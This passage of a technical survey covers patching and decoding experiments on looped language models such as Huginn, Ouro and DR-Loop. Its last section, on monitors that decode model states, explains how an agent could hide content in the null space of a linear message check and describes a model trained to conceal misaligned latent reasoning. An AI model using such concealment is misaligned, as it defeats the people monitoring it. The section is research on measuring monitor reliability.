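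They also used these kinds of edits to improve accuracy, which rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in all 90 of their comparisons on mathematics problems. For Coconut on Qwen3-8B, however, the scores from tuning the edits are identical to the final GSM8K scores, which suggests that they used the same problems to choose the settings and to measure the gain. Even a real gain would show only that the vectors affect the answer.

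### State swaps in small looped models

Small looped models trained on synthetic tasks allow stricter tests because researchers can calculate the correct continuation after any swap. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, the models start from an entity and follow a chain of relations. MR-Loop, the design with one loop per input token, keeps the current entity at a fixed position at the end of the prompt and applies one relation in each loop.

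As in the test with (2×4)+5, the researchers replaced the state at that position with one from another run, which had a different entity and different relations. If the state carries the entity, the model should apply the next relation in its own input to the entity from the other run. On inputs with 19 relations, it did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the eleventh and 95.2% at the fourteenth, although it was trained on at most 11 relations. It never produced the entity it would have reached without the replacement.

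DR-Loop, whose loop count doesn't depend on problem length, spreads the entities along the prompt, so the fifth entity appears at the position of the fifth relation. In problems with 14 relations, the researchers replaced the state at position 5 with one from a donor that had the same relations but a different starting entity, and kept the replacement in place until the end. The final answer then matched the prediction in 73.4% of the 64 problems and the original answer in 12.5%. Without an edit, the model was right 85.9% of the time.

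Because the relations were the same, the predicted answer was also the donor's own answer. But a token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the state at position 5 has no access to relations 6 to 14 and cannot contain the answer that depends on them. The same reasoning applies to the swap by Zhou and colleagues, in which one vector redirected all the remaining steps. They also confirmed that copying a vector back into its own run changed no prediction.

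The DR-Loop experiments include a control that few other studies report, in which the donor has different earlier steps but the same entity at the patched position. Without a patch, the model gave the correct thirteenth entity a probability of 0.745. Patching from a donor with a different twelfth entity lowered this to 0.038, and patching from a donor with the same twelfth entity lowered it to 0.344. The control therefore produced more than half of the full drop without changing the decoded value, so attributing the full drop to the entity would have overstated its effect.

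### Correctly decoded values that the model can't use

A patch with the right value can fail because the state is too old. In DR-Loop, an entity can still be decoded long after the next step can no longer use it.

To test this, the researchers saved a fresh state and an aged state from position 2. The fresh state came from the loop at which the average probability of the correct entity first reached 0.5, and the aged state came from five loops later. They then placed one of them further along the chain, at a position the calculation had just reached, and held it there for one loop. At position 5, for example, a usable state should make the model apply relation 6 to the transplanted entity. In the donor run, relation 3 came next and usually led to a different entity, so the model couldn't produce the predicted entity just by repeating the donor's next step.

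Each transplant's score was the probability that the logit lens gave to the predicted entity at the next position, averaged over 64 problems. The reported score is the highest such average from any later loop. The fresh state scored 0.650 at position 5, and the aged state scored 0.038.

The aged state was still easy to decode, although it had lost about 94% of its effect on the next step. The logit lens ranked the state's entity first in 96.9% of the problems and gave it an average probability of 0.886.

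The researchers then looked for a general difference between the two ages. For each problem b, they subtracted the aged state from the fresh one to get a difference δ_b. They averaged these differences to get δ̄ and rescaled the result to the typical length of an individual difference:

v = s · δ̄ / ‖δ̄‖, where s is the average of ‖δ_b‖

Adding v to the aged state raised its score from 0.038 to 0.698, slightly above the fresh state's. Subtracting v from the fresh state lowered its score to 0.031. Because v was the same for every problem and the problems involved different entities, v couldn't have supplied the right entity. The aged state must still have contained it, but in a form that the next step couldn't use.

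The same vector and the same donor position also worked further along the chain:

| Position of the transplant | Aged state | Fresh state | Aged state plus v | Donor's original next entity, after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.650 | 0.698 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.005 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.336 | 0.555 | 0.056 |
| 14 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
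| 16 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.115 | 0.024 |

From position 11 on, the next step lies beyond the model's training. The adjusted state still worked well at the earliest of these positions, but by position 16 even a fresh state had little effect. The vector also worked with a different donor. Adding it to an aged state from position 6 raised the score at position 14 from 0.006 to 0.377.

The position that receives the entity must also be in a suitable state. Resetting the position after the transplant to its state from before the first loop cut the score for a fresh donor from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the relation was still readable there with a probability of almost 1. A decoder could therefore recover both the entity and the relation from neighbouring positions even when the model fails to combine them.

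The increases in these scores are better evidence than the decreases. Subtracting any vector of the same length as v might break a fresh state, and the experiment on entities doesn't include a random vector for comparison. But a random vector seems unlikely to raise the score from 0.038 to 0.698. The researchers estimated v and tested it on the same 64 chains, so the experiment shows that v transfers to new positions but doesn't test whether it transfers to new chains. They note that fresh and aged states differ in length as well as direction. DR-Loop doesn't normalise its states between loops, so it would be useful to test the effect of rescaling an aged state to the length of a fresh one without changing its direction.

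A similar experiment on MR-Loop, which edited the states of relations instead of entities, did include the missing random control. The researchers took the state of relation 6 from two loops after the model had used it, and put it back when the model needed that relation. The model usually skipped the relation, and accuracy on the next entity fell from 100% to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between unused and used states restored accuracy to 100%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4%. At relation 14, beyond the training range, adding the average difference raised accuracy from 9.4% to 93.8%, which is also the accuracy without an edit.

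In an ordinary run, an old state is probably no longer used, since the next position uses an entity soon after it appears. Patching each position at several loops would show which entities still affect the calculation.

The freezing experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that an answer can also become readable before the state is ready for later positions to use. Freezing each position as soon as its answer was readable caused errors after a single missed update. At loop 3, position 3 reads the loop-2 states of the earlier positions, and only position 1 has missed an update by then. In the models trained only on the final answer, this lowered accuracy at position 3 to 68%. When the researchers instead stored each prediction outside the model and let the states keep changing, all 32 answers stayed correct.

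They found the same pattern in a maze-solving network that another team had trained to avoid overthinking. The network normally solved all 32 test mazes, but it solved none when they froze each pixel at the last loop in which its prediction changed. It solved 28 when they froze the pixels two loops later, and all 32 when they froze them four loops later.

Zhou and colleagues' successful swap also used a vector from the loop where the answer first appeared, but the swapped vector could continue to update. They suggest that these updates may carry timing or order information as well as the answer. The result can therefore depend on whether an experiment writes a state once or holds it in place, and researchers should specify which they did when they publish patching results.

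### Editing one loop or several in Ouro

Updates in later loops can also undo an edit. Wang and Reid tested this on Ouro with questions that depend on an intermediate concept. They changed only the state's component along a Jacobian lens direction, moving it from the original concept to a new one. They made this edit at every token, in the middle layers of the chosen loops. A trial succeeded if the answer changed to the one the new concept implied.

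| Loops edited | Successful trials | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 21% | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 only | 29% | not given | not given | not given |
| 4 only | 25% | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 7% | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The percentages cover 192 trials, including 48 on numbers that all failed. Ouro answered only 42 of the 64 unedited questions correctly, so a success rate near 100% was not possible. The same kind of edit worked 42% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

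Wang and Reid tracked both answers through the loops to find out why the single-loop edits failed. When an edit to loop 2 failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place. Ouro doesn't receive the input again at each loop, but the unedited part of the state still contains the original question, and the later loops seem to work out the original concept again. Edits to loop 4 fail for a different reason, since no later loop can undo them. The original answer is already in first place when loop 4 begins, and in the failed trials the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

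Editing loop 2 alone succeeded in 31 of the country trials, almost as many as the 33 for editing all three loops. Editing every remaining loop is a sensible default, but the country results don't support Wang and Reid's conclusion that it is necessary. The overall advantage of editing all three loops comes from months and animals. Directions for different months are much more alike than directions for different countries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67 against 0.36, which may make it harder to substitute one month for another.

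The result at double strength shows that a larger edit isn't a stronger test. Doubling the edit probably pushed the states outside the range that Ouro's later layers can handle. An investigator who tried only that strength could have concluded that the concepts have almost no effect on the answers.

### Replacing the input that Huginn receives at every loop

Huginn receives the encoded input again at every loop, so an investigator can change the input partway through a run as well as the state. If the state stores the answer, an answer present by loop 7 should stay the same when the input changes later. If Huginn instead keeps recomputing the answer from the input, the answer should change too, even late in the run.

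Wang and Reid tested this in two ways, with 16 loops in each run. First, they weakened the repeated input by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.75, the next token stayed the same for at least seven of eight prompts. At 0.25 or less, it changed for all eight, even when they weakened the input only in the last four loops.

That result could mean that the state has no lasting memory, or that the model broke down without the repeated input, which it always received at full strength in training. To distinguish these explanations, Wang and Reid's second experiment left the state alone and replaced the repeated input with the input from another prompt of the same length, with one word changed. They predicted that Huginn would give the second prompt's answer, which we would have no reason to expect from a broken model.

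The prediction held in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at loop 12. The tests covered three pairs of prompts in both directions and several starting loops. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one nearly ranked first within about four. Huginn's state therefore seems to preserve an answer for only about two loops without support from the input. Three pairs of prompts is a small sample, and a calculation with many steps may depend on the state for longer.

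An investigator should therefore patch Huginn within about two loops of the end, or hold the patch in place through the later loops. Suppose the state from (2×4)+5 is patched into (2×3)+1 only at loop 8 of 16. The model still receives 2, 3 and 1 at every later loop, so it will probably return to 7, even if it did use the patched product. Wang and Reid's concept edits fit this pattern. Editing Huginn near the end of the run worked in 13% of trials, and adding edits to two earlier stretches gave the same rate. Editing only the stretch before the last worked in 3%.

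### When the intervention creates the effect

A patched run combines states that would not normally occur together. After the patch from (2×4)+5, the prompt contains 2×3 while the state contains 8, so the model's response may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

A timing experiment on DR-Loop shows how large this effect can be. The researchers took the state at position 13 from the end of loop 8 and inserted it at the start of the same loop, in the same problem, so the only change was that an update became available one loop early. The highest average probability of the fourteenth entity fell from 0.777 to 0.040, and that of the fifteenth fell from 0.723 to 0.067. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence about what a state contains unless the new answer is the one predicted.

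It also helps to compare the patched run with an unpatched run that should behave the same way. After the patch into (2×3)+1, the later states should start to resemble those of (2×4)+1. If the answer is 9 but the later states resemble those of neither problem, the model may have reached the answer in an unusual way.

Edits to part of a state have a subtler problem, which can produce even a correctly predicted answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such an edit can switch on a pathway that is normally inactive. Take a tiny network that stores the product in its first and third hidden numbers, while the second is always 0. Later layers ignore the first number, compute twice the second plus the third, and add 1:

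- For (2×3)+1, the hidden numbers are (6, 0, 6) and the answer is 2×0 + 6 + 1 = 7.
- For a donor with the product 8, they are (8, 0, 8).
- An investigator patches only the direction that weights the first two numbers equally. This adds 1 to both, giving (7, 1, 6).
- The answer becomes 2×1 + 6 + 1 = 9.

The model reads the product from the third number, which the edit never touched. Because the prediction was 9, the experiment seems to show that the model reads the product from this direction. The direction combines the first number, which differs between the problems but has no effect on the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but is always the same. Editing along it therefore lets the difference in the first number change the second, and this changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, in a task about identifying people in a sentence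 and in factual recall.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion in that work is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to reject every edit to part of a state, but it doesn't show that any particular direction is free of the illusion. An investigator can check a direction by splitting it into its parts and patching each one separately. In the tiny network, patching the first number alone leaves the answer at 7, and so does patching the second, since it is 0 in both runs. Patching the third changes the answer to 9.

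Whole-state swaps, such as those in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, avoid this problem because they don't select a direction. Wang and Reid's concept edits are more vulnerable to it, because a Jacobian lens selects directions to which later layers are sensitive on average, whether or not ordinary states vary much along them. They can also read concepts such as "Italy" from unedited states with their lenses, however, which makes a purely inactive pathway less likely.

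The problem is worse for methods that learn how to make the edit. These methods fit a mapping from the model's states to the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as "product" and "number to add". They then change a variable, convert the result back into a state and check whether the model gives the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly general assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also fitted mappings to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, and the models still gave the predicted answer 100% of the time.

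The usual safeguard is to allow only linear mappings, which are much less able to do the calculation themselves. Sutter and colleagues object that this assumes models store information linearly, and a model that stores it nonlinearly could fail the test despite using the value. Testing the mapping on new problems helps, as does fitting it in the same way to an untrained model.

For (2×3)+1, an investigator should also fit a mapping to an algorithm that the model probably doesn't use, such as adding 3 and 1, then adding another 3. If this algorithm predicts the new answer correctly as often as multiplying and then adding does, the success rate gives no reason to prefer either account.

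## Interpreting a failure to decode or to intervene

Decoding and patching often produce null results: the decoder doesn't return the expected value, or an edit leaves the answer unchanged. The value may be absent, but there are four other explanations, and each calls for a different test:

| Explanation | Next test |
|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | Run it without edits and keep only the problems it solves |
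| The value is in a form the decoder can't read | Try another decoder, then other tokens and layers |
| The model holds the value but isn't using it for the current output | Patch the states that may hold it, then ask a question that needs it |
| Later loops repair the edit | Decode the value after each later loop, then repeat the edit in all of them |
| The value is absent | Look for another calculation that gives the same answer, and patch one of its values |

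A failure to decode or intervene can have several explanations at once. The hardest to establish is that the intermediate value is absent, because no decoder can read every format the value might be stored in. The best evidence that a model doesn't need the 6 in (2×3)+1 is evidence that it reaches 7 another way.

### When the model can't do the task

Wang and Reid changed the intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions and counted how often the answer changed to match. The edit worked 47 times on Qwen3.6-27B, 26 times on Ouro and 5 times on Huginn. Without edits, the models answered 57, 43 and 25 of the questions correctly. If every successful edit was on a question the model could answer, the success rates on those questions would be 82%, 60% and 20%. Huginn's weakness at the task therefore explains only part of its low score.

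A model can fail a task even when a value relevant to it is readable. Huginn failed all eight questions about who wrote a passage, although the lens could read the passage's language whenever the question made it relevant. Because Huginn gave no correct answers, editing the language value couldn't have spoiled one. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) found that Huginn gained nothing from extra loops and couldn't learn to follow a chain of pointers under any intervention tried. A failure to decode the chain on that task would therefore not be evidence about the decoder.

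### Values that a decoder can't read

In other cases decoding fails even though the model clearly can do the task. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped model with 30 million parameters on questions that chain facts together, then tested it on 340 new questions with chains of one to ten facts. The correct answer reached first place on 334 of them, but the intermediate entities never became readable through the output matrix. Lam-Muir decoded at the end of each loop, and ten-fact chains took only about four loops, so the model may have passed through several entities within a loop. The entities could also be at other tokens, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* found in DR-Loop, which follows the same published design as Lam-Muir's model.

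A decoder's design can also guarantee a null result. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to judge from CODI's latent tokens whether a given number appears in the reference solution. Guessing scores 50%, and a linear probe scored 50.1% on both the GPT-2 and Llama versions. A small transformer that compares the state with the number scored 76.2% and 74.2%, respectively. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers zeroed or shuffled the states.

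The linear probe probably could not have succeeded, because it adds a score for the state to a score for the number and so can't represent whether the two match. A linear probe that chooses a value from a fixed list, as in Liang and Pan's study, doesn't have this problem. The transformer could have combined the question's numbers itself.

How an investigator counts matters too. Wang and Reid asked models to keep lists of words in mind and counted how many they could decode as each list went on. They first counted words that ranked highly in a Jacobian lens readout. They then used gradient pursuit, which rebuilds a state from up to 25 lens directions, and counted a word if its direction was among them:

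| Model | Words found by rank | Words found by pursuit | Pursuit, with a minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Huginn | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Changing the estimator roughly doubled the counts for Ouro and Huginn and nearly tripled Qwen's, with the same models and word lists. Wang and Reid conclude that the counts measure what their methods can detect rather than the models' memory. The largest model also has the lowest count, which would be odd if the counts measured memory. Even 50 lens directions explain only 4% of the variance in Qwen's states, 10% in Huginn's and 22% in Ouro's, so neither method could find a word stored in the remaining variance. The higher counts may include false matches, because pursuit without a minimum weight keeps selecting directions that contribute almost nothing. Scoring words that were never on the list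 would show how many matches are false.

### Values that the model holds but isn't using

A model may keep a value for later without using it for the next token. Wang and Reid argue that a Jacobian lens can't detect such idle content because the lens is built from average effects on a later state. If a component u of the state has no average effect, then Ju = 0 and J(h + u) = Jh, so the readout is the same with or without u.

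They use this to explain a null result in all three models. When they asked a model to bring a concept to mind, the concept was no more readable than matched foils, and asking for it made no difference. But the models may never have brought the concept to mind, in which case there was no idle representation of it to find.

The blind spot also depends on how the model usually uses a direction, not on whether it is using it now. Suppose a direction stores a product, and later layers read that direction in one text out of ten. The average effect is then a tenth of the full effect, and the lens applies this average whether or not the model is using the product. The lens can therefore return a value that the model isn't using if it is stored along a commonly used direction, and miss one that the model is using if it is stored along a rarely used direction. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian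 Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) likewise derives that the lens favours coherent features, which are directions whose effects are strong and similar across states.

The original lens also averages effects on later tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. It could therefore still show a word that the model will not output until its next sentence.

To test for an idle product, an investigator could let the model answer (2×3)+1 and then ask for the product. A correct reply isn't enough, because the model can multiply again. The investigator could also replace the earlier states with those from a problem whose product is 8. If the model then replies 8, although the prompt still contains 2×3, the substituted states held the product, or at least the numbers needed to calculate it.

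### Edits that later loops repair

Even ordinary transformers can compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy. A looped model has more opportunities to compensate.

Wang and Reid tested this on 42 questions that Ouro answered correctly. In one experiment they removed the lens direction for the concept that the question was about. In another they removed the ten lens directions that gradient pursuit selected first when rebuilding each state:

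| Edit | Correct answers left after removing one direction | After removing ten |
|---|---|---|
| Loop 2 only | 42 | 6 |
| Loop 4 only | 32 | 0 |
| Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 30 | 0 |
| Control directions | 42 | 37 |

Someone who ran only the one-direction edit in loop 2 could have concluded that the loop contributes nothing to these answers. Wang and Reid's explanation is that later loops can restore one missing direction but not ten.

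Repair in later loops is needed to explain at most 12 of the 42 unchanged answers, because the paper also reports that removing the single direction in loops 2, 3 and 4 left the other 30 unchanged. For those 30, Ouro may store the concept along additional directions, or the answers may not depend on the concept after loop 1.

The ten-direction result has a weakness too, because pursuit selects directions that make up a large part of the state, while the control removes directions for ten random words, which probably make up much less. The drop to 6 may therefore be partly due to general damage. A better control would remove an equally large part of the state but leave the concept in place. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablation size as something to measure, and counts zeroing a direction and setting it to its dataset average as different doses.

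Decoding after each loop tests for repair more directly. If the concept disappears in loop 2 and returns in loop 3, a later loop restored it. If it never disappears, the edit missed another copy.

A wider edit can still produce a null result. In Huginn, removing ten directions near the end of the run eliminated all 28 correct answers, but removing them one stretch earlier left 27 of the 28 correct. This fits the evidence that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the repeated input.

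### Swapped and newly injected concepts

Huginn produced both the best and the worst results in Wang and Reid's tests of whether a model names an edited concept. When Huginn was about to name a concept, they swapped that concept's lens direction for another's, and the new concept reached the top five tokens in 124 of 126 trials (98%). They also injected concepts that Huginn wasn't computing and asked what it was thinking of, but none of the 97 injected concepts reached the top 100. Ouro ranked the injected concept first 31% of the time, while Qwen never ranked it higher than 173rd.

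The injections had some effect on Huginn, improving the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258 at the highest strength. But stronger injections don't seem to be the solution. For "lightning", the weakest injection improved the rank from 15,969 to 3,755, and one 16 times as strong improved it only to 3,151. In Ouro, the same range of strengths took "lightning" from rank 1,809 to rank 8.

Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to its being trained with a loss on every loop. The loss may explain it, but Ouro is the only one of the three models trained this way, and it differs from the other two in many other respects. The swap replaces an existing concept and the injection adds a new one, but they also change different tokens. The swap covers every token, including the one where the model produces its answer, so it may do little more than replace a word the model was about to output. The injection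 covers only the user's instruction and can affect the answer only through attention. Injecting a new concept at the answer token, and swapping an existing one only in the instruction, would separate the effect of the concept being new from the effect of which tokens are changed.

### The missing steps in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues' rank curves for Huginn didn't show the intermediate result appearing before the final one. They used only questions that Huginn answered correctly, so an inability to solve them can't explain this null result. They left open the possibility that the steps are too subtle or too distributed for their lenses to detect, and suggested activation patching as a next step.

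Later studies of small models make both possibilities more credible. In *Inside the Loop*, the output head tracked every step in only one training run for each loop count, while linear probes recovered every step in most runs on four-step paths. One model with 16 loops reached the right answer even though the probes never recovered steps 2 to 7. DR-Loop's intermediate values appear at earlier tokens, and Lu and colleagues decoded only the last token.

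Results on Huginn make a long chain of calculation across loops less likely. Without the input, its state preserves an answer for only about two loops, so a calculation that needs a result for many loops would have to keep recomputing it. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* found no gain from extra loops, which is also evidence against a long chain. A short calculation is still possible within one or two loops, or at an earlier token. None of these studies patched the intermediate results in Lu and colleagues' arithmetic questions. An investigator could do this at each token, starting with the last two loops.

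### What a monitor can infer from an empty readout

A monitor that decodes a model's states during use has to interpret nulls all the time, usually without follow-up experiments. How much an empty readout means depends on the decoder's miss rate, which is how often it fails to return a value that is there. Investigators can measure this by planting known values:

1. Run the decoder on cases without the value and set an alarm threshold. With 99 such cases, an alarm for any score above the fifth highest gives at most 5% false alarms, provided that new cases resemble the old ones.
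2. Run it on cases that contain the value, and count how many stay below the threshold.

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on messages that one Qwen3-4B agent sent to another as internal vectors. They replaced some messages and compared the facts decoded from each message with the sender's public statement. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the check detected 93.1% of the replacements.

An empty readout multiplies the odds that the value is present by m/(1 − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If the probability that the value is present was 10% before the readout, it falls to 0.8% with m = 6.9% and f = 5%, but only to 6.8% with m = 62% and the same f.

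The miss rate depends heavily on which concepts investigators inject. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, an ordinary transformer, and measured how often the model detected them. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but the model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. "Garlic" and "thunderstorms" were easy to detect, while "irony" and "pillows" were among those it never detected. A test that used only easy concepts would greatly overstate the method's reliability.

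How the value is planted also matters. For a token whose row in the output matrix is w, the Jacobian lens direction is d = Jᵀw/‖Jᵀw‖. Adding αd to a state raises the lens's score for that token, before normalisation, by wᵀJ(αd) = α‖Jᵀw‖. For positive α, this can't be negative, whatever the model does with the edit, so the lens is almost certain to detect a large enough value planted along its own direction. Values the model computes itself make a fairer test, especially where patching has confirmed that the answer depends on them.

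Interventions need known positives for the same reason. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined features labeled by the concept they respond to. Removing a feature confirmed its label in 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for matched controls. The other 55% may include both wrong labels and correct ones whose effects the test missed. If the test detects three-quarters of real effects, for example, about 60% of the labels are right.

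A planted-value test gives much less evidence about values that a model would hide or encode differently. For example, the message check compresses each message m with a fixed linear map f, so any change δ with f(δ) = 0 gives f(m + δ) = f(m). Wang and colleagues point out that the check can't detect such a change. A sender that put its private content in such changes would escape detection every time, even though the check's measured miss rate on ordinary replacements is 6.9%.

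*Ulterior Motives* (2026) comes closer to testing concealment. It trained, rather than edited, a Coconut-style GPT-2 to have misaligned latent reasoning while more than 91% of its outputs remained moral. The misaligned reasoning was still geometrically distinct from ordinary reasoning. But the researchers chose the behaviour and knew which runs contained it, and a model that learned to conceal something by itself might encode it differently. A harder test would train a model to keep using a value while hiding it from the monitor's decoder, then measure the miss rate again. The new rate would apply only to the hiding strategies the model learned in that training.
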